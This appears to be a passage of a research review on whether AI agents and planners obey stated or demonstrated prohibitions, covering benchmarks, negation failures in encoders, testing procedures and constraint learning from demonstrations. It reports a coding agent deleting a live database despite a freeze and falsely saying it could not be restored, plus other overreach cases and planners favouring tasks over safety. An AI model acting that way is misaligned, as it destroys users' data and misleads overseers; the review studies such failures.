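The largest study of this question, by Zhang and colleagues, tested 23 models with a benchmark called DESPITE. Each model makes a plan from a formal description of its surroundings, a goal and the actions it can take. A program then checks whether the plan works and whether it triggers a hidden danger, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. For example, putting a knife on a table counts as dangerous if the description includes a child near the table.

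Zhang and colleagues separate two abilities. Feasibility, $F$, is the share of tasks for which the model produces a plan that reaches the goal. Safety intention, $SI$, is the share in which the plan avoids the danger, whether or not it would work. To measure it, the program pretends that every action is possible and looks only at whether a danger results. The share of tasks with a plan that is both workable and safe, $S$, turned out to be close to the product:

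$$S \approx F \times SI.$$

For GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, $F$ was 0.995 and $SI$ was 0.814. Their product is 0.81, which matches the measured value of $S$.

Feasibility rose much faster with model size than safety intention did. Among 18 open models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), a tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of 27 percentage points in feasibility but only 4.5 in safety intention. Feasibility ranged from under 1% to 99%, while safety intention stayed between 38% and 57%. Larger models produced more safe plans mainly because more of their plans worked.

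Newer models didn't reliably do better either. Three commercial models that reason at length before answering reached a safety intention of 72% to 81%, but GPT-5.1, which came out after GPT-5 and ran without that reasoning, got 55%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 50%. Reasoning wasn't enough by itself, since it raised one DeepSeek model's feasibility by 48 points but its safety intention only from 46% to 57%. Two Qwen models produced fewer workable plans with it. Even Gemini 3 Pro, which failed to find a working plan in only 0.4% of the tasks, produced a dangerous plan in about 28%.

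All of this concerns dangers that nobody mentioned. The best evidence on how model size affects obedience to stated rules comes from Lu and colleagues, and it shows a similar pattern. With the conditions written out, three versions of the model InternVL3, with 8, 38 and 78 billion parameters, completed 39%, 61% and 72% of the household tasks. They met 66%, 76% and 73% of the relevant conditions. Task completion rose with each increase in size, but the share of conditions met did not rise beyond 38 billion parameters. These figures cover one family of models, and GPT-4o did much better, at 91%, so size is not the only thing that matters.

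Training may matter more. Huang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of safe and unsafe plans. It produced safe plans for 86% of the tasks in their benchmark, compared with 82% to 83% for planners based on the far larger GPT-4.

The models in the two tests with stated rules date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced them. The newer models probably break fewer written rules, but DESPITE gives reason not to infer this from better planning alone.

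### Why break a rule that is in the prompt?

A model may break a rule in its prompt for several reasons, which call for different remedies. It may have the rule available but fail to apply it at the step where it matters. It may detect the conflict and still take the action that advances the task. It may fail to identify the object the rule covers. The rule may also lose its influence as more text follows it.

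Torres-Fonseca and colleagues come closest to separating the first two from a lack of knowledge. They placed six kinds of hazard in simulated kitchens, such as a phone in the sink where the robot has to wash a knife. They asked one copy of a model whether the scene contained a hazard. Another copy played the robot and had to choose the action that removed the hazard as its next step.

When the models received a text description of the scene as well as a picture, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 92.5% of the hazards but removed only 60.1%. Qwen 3 VL 32B, an open model, identified 57.2% and removed 19.7%. The robot received a correct record of all earlier actions at every step, so errors from earlier in the task couldn't have carried over.

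Some of this gap may come from the questions themselves. Nearly all the models reported a hazard more than half the time in scenes where the researchers had put none. A model that reports hazards everywhere will identify many of the real ones without understanding the scene especially well. The robot's test was also strict, because only one action counted as correct.

Still, most of the wrong actions in the robot tests were steps towards the goal. Without a hazard in the scene, Qwen 3 VL 32B chose the right next action 80.7% of the time, so it could plan. In DESPITE, Zhang and colleagues found that the more extra actions the safe plan needed, the more often models chose the dangerous one. The extra actions had almost no bearing on whether models could find a working plan at all. Both results suggest that models often put the task ahead of safety when nobody has stated a rule.

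An agent may also put its task ahead of a written rule. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues tested something close to this by having one copy of the model look for hazards and pass its findings to the copy playing the robot. With these warnings, Qwen 3 VL 32B removed 71.1% of appliance hazards, such as metal in a microwave, up from 0.7%. Averaged over all six kinds of hazard, however, the share removed rose only from 19.7% to 32.5%, although the first copy could identify 57.2%. For fire hazards, the share fell from 71.2% to 43.7%. Naming the danger therefore helps a great deal in some cases, but the robot can read a correct warning and still carry on with the task.

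IS-Bench reports more favourable results, perhaps because its planners never had to choose between reaching the goal and meeting the conditions. Human annotators confirmed that every task had a plan that did both, so a planner could treat a condition such as "the stove is off" as one more thing to do. When an agent has been given the folder sentence and the disk is full, there may be no such plan, and high scores on IS-Bench are weak evidence of what the agent would do then.

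Failure to recognise objects is easier to demonstrate. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 52.5% of the kitchen hazards from pictures alone and 92.5% when it also had the text description. In Lu and colleagues' tests, drawing boxes around the visible objects raised the share of hazards that planners could list beforehand by 13.5 percentage points on average. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which had models look for unsafe actions in videos of household robots, also found that the models often missed critical objects.

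Even with a written rule, the planner has to find the things the rule covers. This is less of a problem for the sentence about the folder, because the planner receives file names as text. But a link can still hide where the photos are, and a model that never checks the link will break the rule without any sign of a conflict.

The evidence about long contexts is mostly indirect. The reference plans in IS-Bench have at most 15 steps, whereas a software agent may issue hundreds of commands after reading the rule. Zhang and colleagues added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to the descriptions of 50 tasks, and safety intention fell by 11 percentage points on average. GPT-5 mini's safety intention fell by 24 points, even though it still found working plans almost every time. However, these tasks included no stated rule, and the extra text might weaken a model's compliance with a stated rule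 less than its caution about an unstated danger.

A direct test would put the same prohibition at different distances from the step where it matters, and in some runs repeat it just before that step. If the agent obeyed when the prohibition was repeated, distance would be the likely cause of the violations in the other runs. If it still broke the rule, the conflict with the task would be a better explanation.

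### Agents with access to real files

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to make no further changes without his permission. According to his posts on X, the agent then deleted the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and about as many companies. It also told him, falsely, that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable.

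The agent broke a rule stated in plain words, but it is harder to establish why. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked. A language model writes such an explanation afterwards, from the conversation so far, so the explanation may have little to do with what led to the command. The incident is equally consistent with the agent failing to apply the rule and with the task outweighing it.

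Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. The system would then enforce the limit, as it does with file permissions, instead of relying only on the agent to obey a written instruction.

One incident can't show how often agents break such rules. But Anthropic's 52 real examples of overreach by Claude Code show that it isn't an isolated case, even if some of those users hadn't stated any limit clearly. To measure how often an agent breaks a clear limit, a researcher could give it the folder sentence and ask it to free 10 gigabytes. The folder would contain enough unneeded files in half of the runs and too few in the other half. If the agent broke the rule mainly when there were too few, the likely reason would be pressure to finish the task.

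A planner that usually follows written rules can still be too unreliable to protect files that have no backup. In IS-Bench, GPT-4o met 91% of the relevant conditions when it was given them in writing. At that rate, an assistant with ten independent occasions per job to break the folder rule would complete only 39% of its jobs without a violation. A rule about deleting files is probably easier to follow than a set of kitchen conditions, and a current model may well do better. But even at 99% per occasion, about one job in ten would include a violation.

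The sentence is worth including in the prompt even when permissions already block the deletion. An agent told about the limit can look for files inside the folder from the start, or report early that there aren't enough, instead of running into refused commands and trying to get around them.

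## Testing on new wordings, new prohibitions and new surroundings

An agent that obeys "don't delete files outside this folder" in one test may fail when another owner types "leave everything else alone", or when some of the files are on a cloud drive. To judge a good score, we need to know how the test differed from the training. It can differ in at least six ways:

| What is new | In training | In the test |
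|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Don't step on the lava" | "Keep your feet off the hot orange stuff" |
| Layout | Lava in scattered patches | Lava in a wall with one gap |
| Task | The key is worth 3 points | The key costs 3 points |
| Object | Lava, water and grass | "Don't step on the ice" |
| Combination of known parts | "No lava after water", "no water after grass" | "No lava after grass" |
| Kind of prohibition | Limits on number, distance and order | "Don't step on the lava unless the maze is on fire" |

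The list is ordered roughly from easy to hard, though an awkward layout can be harder than a new object. Owners who type their own prohibitions will eventually need all six.

### What the published tests changed

The constraints in HazardWorld's test set are new wordings of prohibitions from its training set, although Yang and colleagues describe the two sets as having separate textual constraints. A good score is therefore no evidence that an agent can follow a rule it never trained on.

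The other systems compare as follows:

| System | New in the test | Same as in training |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint checker (Prakash and colleagues) | Task | Sentence patterns |
| POLCO (Yang and colleagues) | Wording, layout, task, and two prohibitions at once | Rules and terrains |
| Similarity detector (Lou and colleagues) | Descriptions of events, since it trained only on sentences | Kinds of hazard |
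| SMALL (Wang and colleagues) | Sentences, for the encoder only | Prohibitions, for the agents |
| TTCT (Dong and colleagues) | Trajectories, and in one test the layout | Nearly all sentences |
| Labelling function (Li and colleagues) | Combinations of known conditions | The conditions themselves |
| ConformalNL2LTL (Sundarsingh and colleagues) | Kinds of task | The logical operators |

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned SMALL's encoder on 30 groups of three sentences from a separate collection, so the encoder had to handle new sentences later. However, they trained and evaluated the agents under the same prohibitions.

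Household planners are hard to place on this scale because their language models were trained on so much text that an outsider can't tell which prohibitions are new to them.

### From HazardWorld to LavaWall

Dong and colleagues tested the biggest change of surroundings. They trained TTCT, their system for judging whole trajectories, on the HazardWorld grid and then used it without fine-tuning in another grid world, LavaWall. At the start of each episode, LavaWall generates a wall of lava with a single gap, and the agent must reach the reward on the other side without stepping on the lava.

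The goal is the same as in HazardWorld. Dong and colleagues say the hazardous materials are different, but they name only lava, which HazardWorld also contains. The layout clearly differs, since an agent can often walk round a patch of lava but has to find the gap in a wall. On the scale above, this is a new layout, not a new object.

Dong and colleagues transferred only the cost predictor to the new environment, LavaWall. They trained the agent there, using the costs that TTCT predicted. They report a low violation rate, "comparable" to that of an agent trained on a hand-written cost, but show the result as a bar chart and give no figures in the text.

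This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The TTCT agents broke the prohibition less often than the agents with the hand-written cost on the original grid, but only did as well as them in LavaWall. The predictor may have become less accurate in the new surroundings. Alternatively, the hand-written cost may work better there, because a single step on the lava breaks the prohibition and there are no earlier touches to penalise. If stepping on lava also ended the episode, as violations did on the original grid, even an agent with a poor cost signal had an incentive to look for the gap.

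A more direct test would measure TTCT's precision and recall on runs recorded in LavaWall. Replacing the lava with a material that TTCT had never processed would test whether it can handle a new object.

### Why "on" and "off" can score alike

"Stay off the lava" and "stay on the lava" have the same topic and differ in one word. An encoder learns which texts, or which texts and pictures, belong together, and the topic is usually enough to decide that. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* how this happens with CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions. Captions rarely mention what a picture doesn't show, and a training batch hardly ever contains both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass", so CLIP can match most pictures using the nouns alone.

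According to Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, CLIP's score for a caption that names two things is close to the average of its scores for each, whatever words connect them. Take the caption "grass but no lava" and suppose that a thing scores 0.9 when it is in the picture and 0.1 when it isn't:

| Picture | Grass | Lava | Average | Grass and (1 − lava), lower of the two |
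|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Lava only | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The picture that shows both has the highest average, although the caption rules it out. The last column subtracts the lava score from 1, which applies the "no" outside the encoder, and gives the right order.

A violation detector with this weakness can still pass most tests, because reacting to the word "lava" alone is enough to enforce "don't step on the lava". The weakness shows only when a sentence names what is *allowed*, as in "stay on the grass" or "avoid everything except grass", because the detector would then penalise the agent for obeying. All of Lou and colleagues' prohibitions named the hazard to avoid, so their tests could not have exposed this.

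### Measured failures

The problem affects encoders for text, images and sound. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine text encoders placed the negation closer to the original, and the ninth placed the two equally close. But across a larger set of sentences, the encoders placed close paraphrases nearer than the negation in 77% of cases. With looser paraphrases, which people rated as roughly similar, the negation was nearer about half the time. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), negating one of two almost identical sentences raised their cosine similarity from 0.96 to 0.98.

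In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) asked models to pick the right description of a photo from four. On one set of photos, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description stated what the photo showed, but only 3% when it stated what was missing. CLIP scored below the 25% expected from guessing because it favored descriptions that mentioned something visible, such as "this image does not include a dog" for a photo of a dog. Versions of CLIP with up to seven times as many parameters did no better.

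Alshehri and colleagues ranked photos by how well they matched "a cat" and then "no cat", and did the same for other objects. The two rankings should be opposites, but their correlation was 0.94. For the "no" phrase, a photo without the object outscored one with it only 11.2% of the time.

Exceptions cause similar trouble. *Omni-Embed-Audio* (2026) tested four models on searches for sound recordings. All four were worse at keeping the excluded recording low in the results when the search was "male speech without a female voice" than when it was just "male speech". Naming the excluded sound drew the search towards it. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found that audio encoders also largely fail to represent which sound a phrase excludes. An encoder with this fault would barely distinguish "walk on grass, not lava" from "walk on lava, not grass".

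Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *NegVQA*, tested 20 models that answer questions about pictures on 7,379 questions and found that they did much worse when the question contained a negation. Performance on these questions first fell and then rose with model size, so the largest current models may do much better than the ones tested.

### Does training on negation help?

Alhamoud and colleagues trained CLIP further on millions of captions with negations, and its score on the four-way questions about another set of photos rose from 39% to 54%. But the retrained model scored 12.7% on Alshehri and colleagues' "no cat" test, barely above the original model's 11.2%. The extra training had included multiple-choice questions in the same form as the four-way questions, so the model may have learned to handle that form more than the word "no". None of the five retrained models that Alshehri and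 colleagues compared scored above 19%.

Sammani and colleagues give another reason to distrust improved search results. They had a larger model check separately whether a retrieved photo fitted the query in general and whether the excluded object was absent. The first photo returned by NegCLIP, a retrained model, passed both checks 53% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. But the gain came mostly from finding photos that fitted in general. Among those photos, about 85% lacked the excluded object for both models.

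*Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) reports larger gains from retraining, averaging 51% on one group of negation tasks and 12% on another. That model would be worth running on the "no cat" test too.

CLIP does encode negation in its inner layers, but this has very little effect on the similarity score. Sammani and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numbers in those layers, and it could tell captions from their negated versions with at least 99% accuracy. Alhamoud and colleagues also found a text encoder that separated "X" from "not X" neatly, while Cao's encoders placed negated sentences very close to the originals. These results are probably compatible, because two groups of points can lie very near each other and still be cleanly separated.

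The more dependable remedy is to handle logic outside the encoder. Alshehri and colleagues had a language model split each caption into objects and logical words, used CLIP only to score the objects, and had a program apply the "and", "or" and "not". Accuracy on five kinds of logical caption rose from 58% to 86%, where guessing gives 50%. It was 90% when CLIP was good at recognising the objects and 76% when it wasn't. Using a temporal logic formula with a trained labelling function separates logic from recognition in much the same way.

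### A test procedure

Someone who wants to know whether a system will obey new prohibitions could proceed as follows.

1. **Freeze the system.** Fix its weights, prompts and thresholds before the test. Dong and colleagues set TTCT's threshold to the best cut-off they found when they compared its catches with its false alarms. If they used the same data to measure precision and recall, those figures are slightly too good.
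2. **Collect new wordings** from people who haven't seen the training sentences. Show them pictures of allowed and forbidden runs instead of a written rule, so that they can't copy its words. Then ask other people which runs each sentence forbids, and set aside the sentences they disagree about.
3. **Write pairs of sentences that differ in one decisive word**, and test each pair on a run that one sentence allows and the other forbids.
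4. **Add unseen objects**, some forbidden and some harmless. Without the harmless ones, an agent that avoids everything unfamiliar would get a perfect score.
5. **Test each exception twice**, once where it applies and once where it doesn't. An agent that may cross the lava during a fire should still stay off it when nothing is burning.
6. **Report true violations beside predicted ones**, together with the reward. Include runs in which breaking the rule pays.

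These pairs would do for the third step:

| First sentence | Second sentence | Run that only one of them allows |
|---|---|---|
| Stay **off** the lava | Stay **on** the lava | One step on lava |
| No lava **before** water | No lava **after** water | Lava, then water |
| Touch lava **no more** than three times | Touch lava **less** than three times | Three touches |
| Avoid everything **except** grass | Avoid everything **including** grass | One step on grass |
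| Don't delete files **outside** this folder | Don't delete files **inside** this folder | Deleting one file in the folder |

A pair should count as correct only if both verdicts are right. A detector that misses the decisive word gives both sentences the same verdict, so it gets exactly one right and would score 50% if the tester counted sentences but 0% if they counted pairs. Alshehri and colleagues' benchmark uses similar pairs of captions. The negated caption is correct about half the time, so a model can't do well by always preferring or always avoiding the word "no".

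The last step takes the most work. Wang and colleagues rightly evaluated SMALL with true violation counts that the agents never received, but this requires someone to write a correct check for every test prohibition. Dong and colleagues wrote one by hand for each of their more than 200. Testers therefore still need cost functions, even if everyday language may spare users from writing them.

Violations and usefulness also need separate scores. *E-SENS* (2026), which covers document searches that exclude something, pairs each of its 3,452 queries with one document that answers it and one that it excludes. Researchers can then measure both how often a search finds the right document and how often it returns the excluded one.

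### How many episodes a claim needs

If an agent breaks the prohibition in a share $p$ of its episodes, the chance that $n$ independent episodes contain no violation is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 300 episodes without a violation, $p$ is 0.99%. An agent with a higher violation rate would pass such a test less than 5% of the time, so the result supports a rate below about 1%. Stronger claims quickly become expensive:

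| Violation rate below | Episodes needed, with no violations |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If one violation occurs, the limit for 300 episodes rises to about 1.6%. A tester who wants to allow for one violation and still claim 1% has to plan for 473 episodes. If the developers repair the system after a violation, the count restarts with new episodes.

The episodes also have to be independent samples of whatever the claim is about. If the 300 episodes use ten prohibitions, 30 times each, they can support a claim about those ten. For a claim about prohibitions in general, the sample size is ten, and ten successes out of ten only support a failure rate below 26%. HazardWorld's grid has 197 test sentences, so a perfect result would support a failure rate below about 1.5% for new wordings, but would not support any such figure for new rules. The same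 applies to training runs. Wang and colleagues averaged their results over three runs, and if none of three runs produces an unsafe agent, up to 63% of further runs still could.

### Levels without a test

Published tests exist for new wordings, layouts and tasks. Combinations have been only partly tested, for example in POLCO's test with two prohibitions at once. No published test of a trained interpreter or violation detector seems to cover exceptions to a prohibition, or hazards or kinds of prohibition that were missing from training.

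Several of these tests could use HazardWorld's existing sentences, and only the exceptions would need new ones. A researcher could remove every sentence about grass from the training set and test on grass, which would then be a new object. Leaving out the sentences with a budget of four, or those that forbid lava after grass, would test new combinations. Training on budgets and distances, then testing on sequences, would test a new kind of prohibition.

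POLCO would probably fail the grass test because its interpreter learned English only from the training sentences and would have no way to connect the word "grass" with a tile. A detector built on a pre-trained encoder has a better chance because the encoder already relates "grass" to "lawn" and "meadow", but only if the program that describes the scene mentions the grass.

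## Showing instead of telling: prohibitions learned from demonstrations

An owner can also warn an agent about the grass without mentioning it, by walking around it while the agent records the route. A demonstration is a recorded run by a person or expert that an agent is meant to learn from. It contains only what the expert did, so the agent has to infer a prohibition from what the expert did not do.

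*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with two bridges. The agent earns more reward the faster it reaches its goal, and the lower bridge is quicker. The expert takes the upper bridge because, in the real world, a lion occupies the lower one. The agent trains in a simulator with no lion, but it can infer from the expert's longer route that it should avoid the lower bridge, even without knowing why.

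This inference works only if the agent knows what the expert was trying to achieve. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, assume that it does. Their program generates routes more efficient than the demonstrated one and treats them all as unsafe, since otherwise the expert would have taken one. But people also take longer routes out of habit or by mistake, so other methods treat a detour as evidence, not proof, that the more efficient routes are unsafe.

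### How much one detour proves

Suppose the route over the grass takes 6 steps and the only other route takes 8. A common model of a good but imperfect expert gives each permitted route $\xi$ the probability

$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z},$$

where $R(\xi)$ is the route's total reward, $Z$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over all permitted routes, and $\beta$, the Boltzmann weight, measures how strongly the expert prefers better routes. Let each step cost 1 point and let $\beta$ be 1. If the grass is allowed, the expert takes the detour with probability

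$$\frac{e^{-8}}{e^{-6}+e^{-8}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{2}} \approx 0.12.$$

If the grass is forbidden, the detour is the only route left, so it has probability 1. A single detour therefore favours the prohibition by about 8.4 to 1.

How much this should convince the agent depends on what it believed beforehand. If it initially put the chance that the grass was forbidden at 10%, one detour raises this to 48%, two to 89% and three to over 98%. The result also depends on $\beta$, which somebody has to estimate. With a weight of 0.1 per step, one detour favours the prohibition by only 2.2 to 1, and with a weight of 3 by about 400 to 1.

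Now suppose the maze also has sand in a far corner, and the shortest route across it takes 16 steps. The expert would almost never go that way even if sand were allowed. Seeing the detour raises the odds that sand is forbidden by less than 0.1%, so the agent learns almost nothing about sand.

### Searching for the likeliest prohibition

In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) turn this calculation into a search. Their program needs a map, the reward and a set of demonstrations without violations.

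1. List the candidates. Each one forbids a single state, a single action, or a feature such as grass.
2. Remove every candidate that a demonstration breaks.
3. For each remaining candidate, use the Boltzmann model to calculate what share of the expert's expected routes it would rule out.
4. Add the candidate with the largest share to the list of prohibitions.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the new list in force, until another prohibition would barely improve the match between expected and demonstrated routes.

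The fourth step makes the demonstrations as probable as possible. The probability of $N$ demonstrations under a set of prohibitions $C$ is

$$P(\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{i=1}^{N} e^{\beta R(\xi_i)},$$

provided that none of them breaks $C$. The prohibitions affect only $Z(C)$, which shrinks when they rule out routes that the expert would probably have taken. Forbidding grass removes 88% of the expected routes in the example, so grass goes on the list first. Forbidding sand removes almost nothing, so sand stays off it.

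Scobee and Sastry tested the program on a 9 by 9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. It found forbidden features, actions and tiles, but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom right corner, so an agent would hardly ever have moved that way even without the ban.

They also divided a floor into squares one foot wide and recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on it. The program had learned from other walks, without the obstacle, how strongly people prefer short routes. It marked only some of the obstacle's squares, and it wrongly marked three free ones. With a lower stopping threshold, it would have marked more of the obstacle and probably more free squares too.

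Requiring every demonstration to be free of violations is a serious limitation. If one volunteer in a thousand steps on the obstacle by accident, the second step of the search permanently removes that square from the list of candidates.

### Replacing the list with a neural network

For robots, whose states a program can't list one by one, Anwar and colleagues train a neural network $\zeta$ that gives each state and action a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). The predicted cost is $1-\zeta$. Training alternates between the policy and the network:

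1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as it can while its predicted cost stays close to zero, using the Lagrangian method.
2. Record $M$ runs $\hat{\tau}$ of this policy, and compare them with the expert's $N$ runs $\tau$.
3. Adjust the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta \log \zeta(\tau^{(i)}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\nabla_\theta \log \zeta(\hat{\tau}^{(j)}),$$

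where $\zeta(\tau)$ is the product of the network's outputs over all steps of the run. The first term raises the outputs for what the expert does, and the second lowers them for what the agent does. Where both behave alike, the terms cancel.

4. Add a small pull towards 1 everywhere, so that the network forbids no more than it needs to.
5. Go back to the first step with the new network.

At the two bridges, the first policy takes the lower one. The expert never does, so the network's output for that bridge falls. The next policy takes the upper bridge, as the expert does, and the adjustments shrink toward zero.

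In one test, an agent was supposed to sail round a rectangular track and earned 3 points whenever it moved onto a golden tile. Without the learned constraint, it stepped back and forth on one golden tile, but with the constraint it went round the track as the expert did. Two simulated robots also learned to stay out of a region behind their starting point, even though moving there was easier, and earned about as much reward as the expert.

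The method learns only absolute prohibitions that depend on the present state and action, so it can't learn a rule like "don't touch lava after you touch grass". *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) extends this kind of inference to limits on expected cost, and also assumes the reward is known.

### When everything unvisited looks forbidden

Suppose three detours of 8 steps lead round the grass, and the expert always takes the left one. Forbidding the grass gives each detour a probability of one third. Forbidding the other two detours as well raises the left one's probability to 1, which fits the demonstrations better. Scobee and Sastry point out that if a program may forbid any combination of states and actions, the best-fitting answer is always to forbid everything the expert didn't do. This is why their search adds one prohibition at a time and stops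 early. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another remedy, which is to lower a forbidden set's score by a penalty for its size.

The fault may not show while the task stays the same, because an agent that copies the expert's route never needs other routes. Anwar and colleagues exposed it by giving the constraints learned from one robot to two others, a simple point robot with a different task and a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. With constraints from two simpler methods, neither robot ever entered the forbidden region, but both earned less reward than robots that ignored the constraints, evidently because those methods had forbidden too much. With constraints from Anwar and colleagues' own method, both robots did about as well as an expert.

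A more direct remedy is to show the agent several tasks. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) collect expert runs for many tasks with different rewards and look for one constraint that fits them all. A kitchen helper, for example, shouldn't break plates whether it is making toast or washing up. More tasks help because an expert who goes to a new place shows that the way there is allowed, and because a new task can put a hazard on an attractive route for the first time. In the maze, an expert sent to fetch a ball from behind the sand would either cross the sand, showing that this is allowed, or walk round it, suggesting that it is not.

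Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, with a penalty of 1 for each step it did so. The learner was never given the walls' locations and had to infer them from expert runs for ten combinations of start and goal. When trained on a single task, it inferred walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate constraint for each task and then combining the ten also failed. When trained on all the tasks together, the learner approximately recovered the maze.

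Recovering a constraint exactly is much harder. Kim and colleagues prove that it is possible if there are as many distinct expert policies as pairs of states and actions, and if the constraint reduces the reward each expert can get. For a 13 by 13 grid with four moves, that would be 676 experts, even if a state consists only of the character's position. They therefore settle for a constraint that works well on average for new tasks of the same kind as the old ones. Such a constraint may be wrong about places that none of these tasks lead to.

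A designer can also choose which tasks the expert demonstrates. The method in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) picks the expert's start and goal points so that the resulting route reduces uncertainty about the constraint as much as possible.

If mistakes can't be undone, a designer may want to forbid everything the expert did not visit in the demonstrations. Kim and colleagues discuss a method by Lindner and colleagues (2023) that does roughly this by restricting the agent to mixtures of the demonstrated behaviour. The method doesn't require knowing the expert's reward, but the agent may do very badly at any new task.

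### Different rules behind the same runs

Even when demonstrations identify the right places or files, they may not show the reason. Suppose an owner has ten files she no longer needs, six inside a folder and four outside, and the agent watches her delete five, all of them inside. If she was free to delete any of the ten and chose at random, the chance of this is 6 in 252, or about 2.4%. The recording is therefore 42 times as likely if she was following the rule "don't delete files outside this folder" than if she was free to delete any of them.

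But if the four files outside happen to be the only spreadsheets, the same recording also favours "don't delete spreadsheets" by exactly 42 to 1. More recordings of the same kind would strengthen both rules equally. Telling them apart requires a case where they give different results, such as a spreadsheet saved in the folder.

The expert's goals cause a similar difficulty. According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, so methods generally assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest constraint that fits. If the owner keeps the files that are outside the folder because she likes to reread them, a program that counts only disk space as reward will wrongly infer that deleting them is prohibited. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement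 learning* (2026) addresses a related case where several experts share a constraint but pursue different objectives.

An expert also avoids places that are harmless themselves but lead to a violation. On the grid with the conveyor belt to the lava, no expert steps on the belt, so the belt looks as forbidden as the lava. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that these methods recover exactly this larger set, containing both the violations and the places that lead to them, which is everything outside the winning region that a shield computes.

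The learned constraint also rules out states from which the expert could no longer avoid a violation. This helps an agent with the same abilities as the expert, but it suits an agent with different abilities less well. If a robot that can stop at once learns from one that needs two metres to stop, it will keep further from obstacles than it needs to. When the robot that needs two metres is the learner, it may get too close to an obstacle to stop in time.

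### Recordings of violations

All of these methods learn from good behaviour. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) adds negative demonstrations, which are recordings of what the agent must not do. The agent moves through a 5 by 5 grid described in text, such as "You are in room (1, 2)", and has to reach the opposite corner without entering a danger zone. Partway through training, the researchers add a second danger zone and new demonstrations.

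The learned constraint gives every pair of room and direction a probability of violation. Training pushes this probability towards 1 for each step in a negative demonstration and towards 0 for each step in a positive one. Training therefore also marks the harmless first steps of a negative demonstration as violations, unless they appear in enough positive ones. Dong and colleagues' cost-assignment layer deals with the same problem of finding the steps that mattered.

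Chua and colleagues compared the learned constraint with a hand-coded one and with no constraint, both for a simple agent and for one built on DistilBERT, a small language model. Each cell gives the figure from before the second danger zone appeared, followed by the figure from after.

| Agent and constraint | Reached the goal safely | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, learned | 20.5% → 23.1% | 0.83 → 1.52 |
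| Simple, hand-coded | 21.4% → 21.2% | 1.10 → 1.86 |
| Simple, none | 16.1% → 18.9% | 1.76 → 2.59 |
| DistilBERT, learned | 20% → 20% | 0 → 0 |
| DistilBERT, hand-coded | 90% → 90% | 0.08 → 0.04 |
| DistilBERT, none | 29.6% → 28.9% | 1.34 → 2.18 |

The zeros are the paper's most striking result, but that agent reached its goal in only a fifth of its episodes. The spread over the ten trials matches what you would see if two trials always succeeded and eight never did. With the hand-coded constraint, the same language model nearly always succeeded and seldom broke the rule. For the simple agent, the differences between the learned and hand-coded constraints are well within the variation between trials.

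Despite the paper's title, the simple agent's constraint is a table of numbers rather than a readable sentence. Outside a simulator, negative demonstrations are also as hard to obtain as the recorded violations that Xue and colleagues used in their tests.

### Telling and showing compared

The clearest direct comparison of the two ways of teaching was done with people. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) paired strangers online for a game with coloured shapes. Collecting a shape earned or lost one point, depending on its colour, form and whether it was solid or hollow. The teacher knew the values but couldn't move, and the learner could move but didn't know the values. After each of ten rounds, half of the teachers sent a written message and half replayed the round while the learner watched. At the end, the learners had to give the value of each of the eight kinds of shape.

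In the first experiment, which 208 pairs completed, language worked better than demonstration, and its advantage grew with the complexity of the rule. The coefficients Sumers and colleagues report imply that, with language, the odds of a right answer were about 1.2 times as high for the simplest rules, which depended on one feature, and about 3.6 times as high for the hardest. Learners who had only watched tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one.

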